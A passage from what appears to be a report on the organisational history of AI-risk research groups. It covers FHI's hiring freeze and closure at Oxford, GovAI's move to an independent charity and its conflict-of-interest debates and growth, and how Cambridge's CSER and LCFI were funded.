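That gives about 29 people after one year and 21 after two. The group loses nearly half its members without dismissing anyone, however much money it has. FHI's actual decline also involved GovAI's departure and the resignations of people who saw no future there, so the formula only illustrates how a hiring freeze shrinks a group.

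The freeze probably also cut off funding, because part of the 2018 award depended on hiring, which FHI could not do without permission. Sandberg wrote that a large part of the grant remained unspent, and blamed both the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and the freezes that followed. An anonymous commenter under Pablo's post concluded that FHI must have had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That is probably too high, since the commenter seems to have assumed that FHI had received the whole award, and FHI had already been using the money to hire people for more than two years.

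Financial reserves did not protect FHI either. It had told Open Philanthropy (2017) that it would use its general support grant mainly to increase its reserves and make new hires. Reserves can keep a group going when a donor withdraws, but they can't help when the only body that can sign employment contracts refuses to.

### Help from outside the university

Bostrom and his colleagues began building an alternative before the freeze. They set up the Future of Humanity Foundation as a company on 25 March 2020, and it became a registered charity on 23 November, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *Future of Humanity Foundation*. Its purpose was to advance education, partly by supporting FHI. Bostrom chaired the board. The other trustees were Singh, Malo Bourgon, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy.

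In their job advertisement, *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the founders said the charity would fund research across the country as well as support FHI. The chief executive would distribute philanthropic money and register the charity as a visa sponsor, which would have let it bring in researchers from abroad without going through the university.

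The foundation did little of this. In the year to March 2022 it received £270,351 and spent £72,821, about enough to employ one researcher. It filed no later accounts, and Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* page still lists it as registered but has no financial figures for the next three years. The foundation could legally make grants to people and organisations, sponsor research and provide services. But it could not renew an Oxford contract or release money the university already held, and a researcher on its payroll would not have been a member of the university.

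Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity, in 2017 to help university groups in general. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI said in a call for applications that it gives researchers free services that are "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". These include equipment, software, food, an Uber account and outside experts. Oxford was among the universities where it had worked.

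Open Philanthropy also bypassed the university by recommending $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations, to be paid through the British charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK.

These arrangements could save an academic a week of paperwork over a laptop or a flight, but FHI's researchers still needed Oxford contracts, which was the main problem. The arrangements also didn't rescue one project they might have seemed well suited to help. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world. He was offered philanthropic money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

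### Competing explanations

FHI's closing statement attributed the institute's troubles to "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Sandberg wrote more bluntly of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Carrick Flynn, who had sent and received the 308 emails, commented under Pablo's post that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

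The dates support part of this account, since the trouble over hiring and grants and the founding of an outside charity both came before the freeze. But FHI had worked under the faculty's rules for fifteen years, so the rules alone can't explain why the freeze came in 2020. In 2018, Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty, after which relations got worse, according to several FHI staff. FHI also won its largest award that year and began to expand quickly. Because the two changes coincided, it's hard to tell how much was due to the new chair and how much to the extra work.

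The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, another young group working on large questions about the future, which was still there when Ough published his article in November 2024. Ough described it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival suggests that the faculty could tolerate such an institute and that the problem was specific to FHI.

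Sandberg accepted some of the blame, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and had several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. He also thought it had partly failed to replace its informal habits with a proper structure as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's administration before becoming the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, expected Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty to prove the biggest single cause of the closure.

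Many of the offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter came after the freeze, but it described habits that had existed for years. It also reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

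FHI and the faculty disagreed more deeply about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and in whatever field seemed promising, but he thought the faculty expected to replace a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one. FHI also annoyed Oxford by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy.

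The bureaucratic explanation and Sandberg's admission are compatible, and together they fit the dates better than either alone. Relations were already strained in FHI's early years, as Ó hÉigeartaigh experienced. A faculty can put up with a careless group of four, but a group of 40 needs far more contracts, visas and grant accounts, and each mistake is harder to fix. The most likely explanation for the freeze is that FHI's growth put too much strain on a relationship that neither side had maintained. This is an inference, because nobody from the faculty has publicly explained the decision.

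In the university's statement, officials wrote that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that after such consideration "the decision was made" to close FHI. They did not say who made it or why. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. That could well explain limits on hiring in 2020. It is less convincing for late 2023, when FHI was much smaller and its leaders had proposed several ways to relieve the faculty of managing it. Still, by then FHI had lost most of its administrators, so more of the remaining work fell on the faculty.

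Others might point to the scandal over Bostrom's email as an explanation. In 1996, at 23, he wrote to a mailing list that he believed Black people were "more stupid" than white people. He also used a racial slur when describing how most people would take the remark. On 9 January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology. He repudiated what he had written, but added that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some of FHI's own staff disapproved of the apology. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

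The scandal broke in January 2023, so it can't explain the hiring freeze, which began in 2020, or the loss of staff before 2023. It could have affected the decision not to renew the last contracts, but Bostrom says he asked the university and was told that it had not. Oxford has not disputed his account. Even if the email played no part in that decision, the suspension left FHI without its director for months when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

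In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to causes favoured by the effective altruism movement, and people at Trajan House, including some FHI staff, made trips to the Bahamas to see him. His business collapsed that autumn amid revelations of fraud, which damaged the reputations of those connected with him. This, too, came long after the freeze began. FHI's links to effective altruism were much older, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had "a weird beef" with the movement. That is one unnamed person's impression, and the Global Priorities Institute also had close ties to effective altruism.

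### Where the staff went

Many of FHI's researchers had left well before it closed. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety there, later became head of alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The GovAI team continued its work outside Oxford, and other former staff joined think tanks, government agencies and AI companies.

Of the senior researchers, Toby Ord stayed at the university and took up AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler continued working on AI strategy and governance.

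Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which had been registered as a company in August 2023. The university cleared him that same month, and some months later the faculty decided to let the last contracts expire. According to a commenter under Pablo's post, the initiative's director, Toby Newberry, had worked at FHI or the Global Priorities Institute for several years. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

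## How GovAI left Oxford and became a separate charity, 2021 to 2026

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, three years before FHI closed. It first moved into an existing charity, then became a separate charity in 2024. A job offer to its director determined when it left, but GovAI's leaders had already considered founding a nonprofit.

### The DeepMind offer

In 2021 Allan Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university told GovAI that he could not hold a dual appointment, and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on such an appointment. GovAI explained this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and announced that it would become an independent nonprofit.

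So the centre's place in the university depended on one person's contract, even though it had its own funders, staff and research programme. In principle, Oxford could have let someone else direct it, such as Ben Garfinkel, who soon took over. He was already a research fellow at FHI and had belonged to the group since its Yale days. The post doesn't mention whether anyone proposed a different director.

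GovAI also gave older reasons for leaving. It expected a nonprofit to have "much lower administrative overhead" and more room to expand. The overhead was probably mostly work rather than money. Open Philanthropy capped universities' indirect costs, so leaving could not save much money, but every FHI appointment and grant had to pass through the faculty. GovAI's membership had also spread, and most members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so they did not need Oxford to employ them.

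The older reasons help explain why GovAI chose a nonprofit over a new university or a new Oxford director. They don't explain the timing, since the group had considered the idea before and stayed. FHI's hiring freeze must have made staying less attractive, though GovAI did not mention it. In his annual report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that leaving had brought more flexibility in "hiring, fundraising, operations management, and program development". The faculty had frozen both hiring and fundraising at FHI. He also thanked FHI and Oxford for "an excellent initial home", but GovAI still shared a building and several colleagues with FHI, so it had reason to be tactful.

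### The first step: a fiscal sponsor

Three of GovAI's staff, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, did much of the work of the move, which took several months. They completed the departure from Oxford, arranged fiscal sponsorship and helped raise $3.8 million for the coming years. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor. The fiscal sponsor, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, later renamed itself Effective Ventures, and one of the projects inside it kept the older name.

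GovAI separated from Oxford gradually. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, it had nine core members besides Dafoe and was about to add a tenth. It shared a building with FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and its own sponsor. Garfinkel, now GovAI's acting director, was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team.

After leaving the university, GovAI still did not legally control itself. Under the conflict-of-interest policy it published during the sponsorship, the trustees of Effective Ventures had authority over the organisation. Garfinkel set its direction and made the final decisions on most matters. An advisory board made non-binding recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow. The board's members were Dafoe, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the philosopher Toby Ord and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security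 and Emerging Technology. They were chosen for their knowledge of AI governance, but the trustees, who were also responsible for several unrelated projects, could overrule them.

In practice GovAI operated separately from the sponsor's other projects, and its leaders had more freedom than FHI's. For example, they could advertise a job without asking Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. But the sponsor, like Oxford, held the final legal power, as the following table shows.

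| Period | Legal host | Final legal authority | Dafoe's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | University of Oxford | The university | Director |
| 2021–2024 | Effective Ventures | Its trustees | President, then chair of the advisory board |
| Since 2024 | None | GovAI's own board | Affiliate, with no seat on the board |

### Why Effective Ventures shed its projects

Effective Ventures had received money in 2022 from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, or from people and organisations connected with it. FTX went bankrupt that autumn. To repay creditors, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed. A charity may therefore have to return such a gift, even if it accepted the money in good faith and has already spent it.

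The British and American arms of Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate for $26.8 million. According to Longterm Wiki's *EV updates*, a summary of the group's announcement, this equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The summary also reports that an independent investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that the group's leaders had known of the fraud.

The settlement exposed a weakness of fiscal sponsorship. The sponsor legally owns its projects' money, so a claim against the sponsor threatens all of the projects. GovAI did not name FTX among its main institutional funders, but its funds were in the same group of charities as those of projects that had taken FTX money. Donors to any of these projects had reason to worry that their gifts might go to FTX's creditors. The settlement removed that worry, but a different scandal could have created the same problem.

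In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced the settlement and a plan to turn its projects into independent legal entities. It expected this to take one or two years and cause some friction, but argued that separate organisations would make the wider movement more resilient and let each project choose a structure that suited it. A month later, Zachary Robinson wrote in a comment under his post *EV updates* (2023) that if Effective Ventures survived at all, he expected it to be minimal and no longer sponsor multiple projects.

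A later post, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, was franker about the sponsor's own abilities. It said that the group "was not in a good position" to act as a fiscal sponsor, and described lessons that had taken a great deal of time, money and stress to learn. The collapse of FTX led the group to conclude that it had been the wrong body to sponsor so many projects, though the post reported that other organisations still wanted someone to provide this service.

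The other projects left during the next year and a half. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, completed its exit on 31 August 2024 and set up charities in Britain and the United States. 80,000 Hours completed its exit in May 2025, with one British nonprofit to run its services and a separate registered charity to handle donations (80,000 Hours, 2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* reported that Effective Ventures was winding down and that the two projects planned to leave together, as one organisation, on 1 July 2025.

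GovAI had always planned to become a registered charity, and had called the sponsorship "temporary" when it relaunched. The FTX crisis removed the option of staying and probably affected the timing, but GovAI would presumably have left at some point even if FTX had survived.

### The second step: a separate charity

GovAI completed its exit in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an American parent with 501(c)(3) status and a British subsidiary, a nonprofit company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. GovAI's privacy policy (2026) names the parent as the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. and the subsidiary as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

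Each body has its own board, but the American parent wholly controls the English subsidiary, so the American board has final authority. Ord sat on both boards at first. The subsidiary's other two directors, Anderljung and the operations manager Paul Harding, were GovAI employees. GovAI had worked mostly in England since 2018, but it was now legally an American charity with an English subsidiary. It said the arrangement was meant to ensure that both bodies worked only towards the charitable, scientific and educational ends that American tax law requires.

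GovAI's own staff took over the work that Effective Ventures had done. The operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly to do this work and partly to support more recruitment. Legal fees and other contract services took 13 per cent of that year's spending, or about $790,000, though GovAI did not say how much of this was due to leaving Effective Ventures. GovAI completed its first audit in 2025 and had hired a general counsel by January 2026. FHI had struggled when it lost a single administrator, but in autumn 2026, 22 of the 60 people on GovAI's staff list worked in hiring, operations, executive support, legal affairs, communications and similar roles, not counting the managers who led them. Without a host, GovAI had to employ these people itself, and it could afford to because its income grew so quickly.

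GovAI now gives a shorter history on its website, in which it left the university in 2021 to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit. That was its aim, but it became an American charity only in the second step, three years later. Until then, another organisation's trustees could have overruled GovAI's director.

### The dispute over Dafoe's two jobs

When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, it planned for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. A forum user called ofer saw this as a "severe conflict of interest". Regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price, ofer argued, so a DeepMind employee leading GovAI would have an interest in what it published, or avoided publishing, about regulation. To show that regulation was central to GovAI's work, ofer quoted questions from its research agenda about when the state should get involved and what legal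 tools it could use to control AI companies.

The critic first claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. ofer's amateur calculation gave Alphabet's two founders at most 27 per cent of the votes, so the company's behaviour might depend on what other large shareholders wanted. The main objection largely stands without the claim about legal duty, because a company can still prefer light regulation, and its employees can come to share that preference or worry about their careers.

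In reply, GovAI promised to keep studying regulation. It described its earlier policy work as fairly cautious, and pointed out that it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. It had not yet decided how to handle conflicts but expected to adopt several safeguards:

- no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, would have a majority on the board
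- anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or piece of research would withdraw from the decision, for instance if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were
- most of the people who worked with GovAI would have other employers and would not report to its managers

The point about caution offers little reassurance, since a critic who feared that GovAI would avoid awkward conclusions could see its reluctance to take sides as part of the problem. But GovAI was already cautious before Dafoe's offer, so the habit can't be blamed on DeepMind. The last safeguard is also limited, because although affiliates who don't depend on GovAI for a salary may speak more freely to it, some of them depend on AI companies.

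GovAI had changed the plan by the time it relaunched. Garfinkel led the organisation, and Dafoe became president, advising it and collaborating on research. Dafoe later chaired the advisory board. GovAI adopted a policy that requires team members and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also avoid giving opinions or other input that could bias the result.

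Under the policy, GovAI did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it would refuse any gift that it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy. The critic ofer had wanted a permanent ban, because even the hope of future company money could influence researchers, and had also proposed that every board member should have to approve funding from outside the effective altruism movement. GovAI put neither idea into the policy. It did disclose that Open Philanthropy had provided most of its funding so far.

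Rules on withdrawal work best when there is a definite decision, such as whether to hire a candidate or publish a paper. They do much less to address the other half of ofer's objection, about work GovAI might avoid, because nobody can withdraw from a decision about a project that no one has proposed. The published wording also dates from the sponsorship years. It refers to the authority of Effective Ventures and to Dafoe as chair, and both arrangements ended in 2024.

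A smaller argument about transparency concerned GovAI's 2021 annual report, which originally named a donor who had given through an organisation called Effective Giving. After ofer asked who the donor was, GovAI's staff removed the name, explaining that the donor had wanted anonymity and that the grant letter had omitted this. They said the donor was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry, but without the name, readers could not check this.

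In 2024 GovAI created a formal board, whose members would have legal control and not just an advisory role. This made the position of Dafoe, GovAI's founder, more sensitive, because he worked for a company that GovAI studied. He and Cotra both left at that point, so he could no longer vote on GovAI's affairs. GovAI thanked them for three years of service and gave no reason beyond the change of board, so it is not clear whether Dafoe's conflict of interest played a part.

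After vetting dozens of candidates, the board invited Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to join. Ding, who had written GovAI's 2018 report on China's AI ambitions, was by then a political scientist at George Washington University, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran a research programme on AI at Cambridge. With Ord, who had moved to the Oxford Martin School, they gave academics three of the five seats, although GovAI had hoped in 2021 to avoid a majority from any one sector. The critic's fear that industry would dominate the board had not come true.

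In autumn 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner as directors, but no longer Ord. Four of GovAI's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows worked for Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, who was by then a senior director of strategy and governance there. Another directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's donors, and such ties to companies and donors are common in the field.

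Later publications offer some evidence on whether the original worry was justified. In 2024 GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks, the rules companies set themselves for dealing with dangerous capabilities. This came close to the hypothetical ranking in GovAI's reply. In 2025 they criticised policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a risky model. They also proposed a flexible British regulator for advanced AI. So GovAI did not avoid the subject of regulation. But its publications can't show which projects it dropped or softened, and its staff also advise the companies whose frameworks they study.

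### Growth after the exit

GovAI grew quickly once it controlled its own hiring and its field had become popular. The figures below come from its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, except for the partial 2026 row, which comes from its staff list and a summer job advertisement.

| Year | Staff at year's end | Expenses | Fellowship applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | not given | 670 | 24 |
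| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 18,000 | 81 or 74 |
| 2026, to autumn | about 60 listed | not given | nearly 20,000 | more than 100 |

The figure of 24 fellows in the first row is calculated from GovAI's statement that 36 was a 50 per cent increase. The figure for 2025 is less certain. In his introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel counted 74 participants in the three-month fellowship, but the chapter on training gives 81. The same chapter describes a 125 per cent increase on 2024, which gives exactly 81, and a plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25 per cent, which also fits. So GovAI probably hosted 81 fellows. The lower figure may come from an earlier count or leave out some participants, but the report does not explain the difference.

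Spending almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. Applying GovAI's rounded percentages to the totals shows where the extra $5.8 million went:

| Type of spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and fellows | $3.6 million | $7.1 million |
| Offices and equipment | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Contract services, events, travel and other operations | $1.8 million | $2.4 million |

Offices account for nearly a third of the increase, partly because GovAI had the one-off cost of fitting out new premises in London. Even so, GovAI alone spent about eight times as much in 2025 as the entire field had in 2016, by CEA's estimate. The $3.8 million it raised on leaving Oxford would have lasted less than four months at its 2025 rate of spending.

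Applications rose even faster than spending. In his introduction to the report for 2024, Garfinkel wrote that they had grown more than 100-fold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 applications in 2021. That was an unusually low year, since the first fellowship, in 2019, had drawn over 250. Measured from 2019, the increase was about 39-fold by 2024. GovAI attributed the growth to rising interest in the field, and noticed more applicants who were mid-career or later.

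There were about 28 applicants for every fellow in 2023 and about 270 in 2024. The ratio fell to about 220 in 2025 because GovAI more than doubled the number of places. People chosen from so many applicants might well have succeeded anyway, so it is difficult to tell how much the fellowship itself helps them. In GovAI's first full survey of former fellows, the average respondent thought that it had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. These are self-estimates, and the survey had no comparison group of rejected applicants. A firmer result is that about 60 per cent of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

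A few donors paid for most of this. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a general support grant of $2.8 million, equal to nearly a quarter of GovAI's spending that year. It followed another award in May. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, added $756,000 in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge. GovAI's leaders recognised the danger of relying on so few donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find a wider range. No one on the autumn 2026 staff list has that title, although someone else may do the work.

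### From academic centre to think tank

GovAI called itself a research community when it left Oxford, and in its 2021 relaunch post it wrote of helping "humanity". It now describes itself as a think tank that helps "decision-makers in government and industry" prepare for advanced AI. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* gives the American charity's legal mission as supporting good decisions by "private and public institutions".

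GovAI's research also changed. Its 2021 publications included a study of the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons, a theory of which assets states should treat as strategic, and articles in *The Journal of Politics* and *Security Studies*. These were recognisably the work of political scientists. By 2025 GovAI was publishing on narrower questions that officials or companies might face within months. In one report Amelia Michael compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. She found the totals similar, which suggests that American companies are interested in the Emirates for reasons other than cost.

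Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism, an example of this newer work, estimates how much AI could increase the risk. He supposed that AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of people with science degrees to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed size of a rare disaster. Six subject experts and five forecasters gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

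GovAI also works directly with governments. It has lent staff to the British technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the OECD, and Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It still publishes in scientific journals and conferences, and it employs researchers on two-year contracts much like those at FHI, except that GovAI can renew them itself. GovAI has therefore shifted its emphasis without giving up academic research. An academic centre can wait for an argument to influence other scholars, whereas a think tank has to reach the right official before a decision is made, and has more reason to choose subjects already on the agenda.

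In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. Its leaders wanted to be near policymakers, other nonprofits and a larger pool of recruits, though they admitted that the move would disrupt the staff. The move ended GovAI's presence in Oxford, seven years after it opened there as a university centre and one year after FHI closed.

GovAI then expanded to Washington, where it started its first fellowship in October 2025. It had spent relatively little time with American policymakers in 2024. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, dates the Washington office to 2025, though the successful candidate would still help to find suitable premises. The research team for American policy had six members, and GovAI was looking for someone to lead it and thought it might grow to dozens. GovAI wanted a chief of staff who could work with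 people across the political spectrum and help it to be seen as an "honest broker", which had mattered less when it was a research centre at Oxford.

Several of GovAI's management roles changed during 2026. John Halstead, who had taken over the team that models threats from AI, became director of research. Anderljung, previously director of policy and research, became a principal researcher. Katherine Gilmore now leads operations, the third person to do so since 2024. Garfinkel, now executive director, has remained in charge through these changes and GovAI's changes of host.

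Its training programmes are also becoming less academic. GovAI is taking applications until 22 November 2026 for fellowships in London and Washington in summer 2027. Fellows on the London "Applied Track" do work such as communications, fundraising and event management, sometimes on projects suggested by outside organisations, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which both fund GovAI. A separate, free part-time course teaches AI policy to people in the American government and think tanks.

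GovAI, which depended on other institutions for its legal existence for its first eight years, is also recruiting an entrepreneur-in-residence, who will receive a salary for a year and $150,000 from partner funders to start a charity or company working on AI governance or safety. Former members of GovAI's programmes have already founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI developers, and the Safe AI Forum, which organises international talks on AI safety.

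## Groups that stayed inside universities: Cambridge and Oxford

Leaving Oxford gave GovAI control over its own hiring, but other groups with similar interests have lasted inside universities. Cambridge still has two centres that date from the 2010s. Oxford launched two groups on the ethics and governance of AI, in 2021 and 2023, one of them in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had also housed FHI.

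### How Cambridge paid for its centres

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who later helped fund GovAI. According to CSER's *About us*, they hoped to use a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation to secure humanity's long-term future. The centre studies biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

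CSER started slowly. Tallinn gave the seed money, and two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then paid for a year of workshops, grant-writing and publicity. CSER reported in a funding update that a proposal to the European Research Council was highly ranked but failed in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, three years after its founding, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen.

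A three-year project began the following month with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. According to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the researchers started from a rough model of how to study and manage extreme risks from technology, and planned to improve it by trying out parts of it. The foundation gave another $1,606,435 for a successor project from December 2019 to November 2022. Rees directed that project, but the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists the recipient as "The Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Cambridge", the university's legal name, because CSER, like FHI, had no legal name of its own.

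The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, provided much more money. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the trust for a centre on the opportunities and dangers of AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) opened in 2016 with ten years of funding and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers at CSER had developed the proposal, but LCFI became a separate centre.

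CSER's own finances became steadier in 2019. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that Trinity College set up to support research at Cambridge. Other donors matched the grant. The two directors did not give the sum but wrote that the funding marked CSER's change from a "start-up" group to an established part of the university. They thanked a wide range of funders, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital and the Grantham Foundation, which supports environmental work.

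Catherine Rhodes took over as CSER's executive director at that point. Her predecessor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became co-director and began to lead the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR), which CSER and LCFI run jointly. The programme is the part of Cambridge closest to GovAI. According to the University of Cambridge, AI:FAR's members try to work out which developments in AI could have extreme or lasting effects on society, recommend ways to influence those effects, and help governments and companies act on the recommendations.

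Tallinn was still funding some of this work in 2024, twelve years after he co-founded CSER. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI* lists a $280,000 grant to AI:FAR that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the source of the money and the university as the receiving charity. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Sean_o_h, describes himself there as AI:FAR's director.

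### The regrouping of 2023

In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, LCFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in an Institute for Technology and Humanity. Stephen Cave of LCFI became its director (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). The centres kept their names and research areas, and the institute described itself as a "useful umbrella structure" for them.

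The new institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the university's large divisions, rather than to a single faculty. According to a recent University of Cambridge job advertisement, the institute's manager works with its directors but reports to the school's deputy secretary. In *Humanising Our Digital Futures*, a description of one of its research priorities, the university includes all three centres and promises sustainable infrastructure and long-term development, which no faculty at Oxford promised FHI.

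By the time the Institute for Technology and Humanity opened, the three centres had started Britain's first master's degree in the ethics of AI, and the University of Cambridge planned further master's and doctoral programmes. According to the institute, six assistant professors, two for each centre, have since joined, and all were to teach in their first academic year. At CSER, Alexandru Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. At LCFI, Lucius Caviola studies the psychology of moral decisions and the social effects of AI.

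By 2026 the institute had 27 academic staff across the three centres. Its *Academic staff* page now lists Cave and Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, as co-directors. It lists Rachel Adams as LCFI's executive director and Sonja Amadae as director of CSER, a post that Matt Connelly held in 2023. CSER has continued after several leaders left, whereas GovAI's place at Oxford depended on one leader.

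### Why the Cambridge centres lasted

Long grants are an obvious explanation for why the Cambridge group stayed inside its university. The Leverhulme grant averaged £1 million a year for ten years, enough for a steady team but too little for a sudden expansion. FHI's 2018 award at Oxford was worth up to £4.5 million a year for three years. The faculty there had to process the resulting appointments, while Cambridge's administrators had more time to adjust.

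But the type of funder can't be the whole explanation, because FHI was also a partner in the Leverhulme grant, according to Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The Cambridge centres have also taken money from FHI's and GovAI's funders. CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to EA Forum, and in April 2024 CSER announced an Open Philanthropy award to Marcoci for testing AI agents on real-world tasks.

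CSER's range of subjects probably helped it more than any one funder's patience. A centre that studies volcanoes, pandemics and climate change can apply to foundations that have no interest in advanced AI, and it can shift its work when interest in one subject fades. FHI's interests were at least as broad, but by 2018 it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. CSER did not publish how much each donor gave, so it may have depended more on one or two donors than the long list it thanked suggests.

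Degrees and lectureships came too late to explain the first decade. They matter more for the next one because a university that has admitted students to a course must employ someone to teach them, and the students' fees help pay for the teaching. The institute did not say whether its six new posts are permanent, but an assistant professor is on the ordinary academic career ladder, unlike FHI's researchers on short contracts.

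The host also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Cambridge placed the centres directly under a school in 2023, when they had already survived for seven years or more, and it may have done so because they had proved easy to work with. The move spread the administrative work, so no single faculty now has to do all of it for a group that has outgrown that faculty, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had to do for FHI.

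LCFI's ten-year grant began in 2016, so it runs out at about this time. I-Connect007's *Cambridge Awarded €1.9M to Stop AI Undermining ‘Core Human Values’* reported that Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, gave the centre €1.9 million for a project with the University of Bonn on designing AI that doesn't reinforce discrimination. That money is for one project and cannot replace a decade of support for a whole centre. The Institute for Technology and Humanity was still announcing new projects in July 2026, and the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* invites gifts to CSER, so both centres are still looking for funders.

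### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

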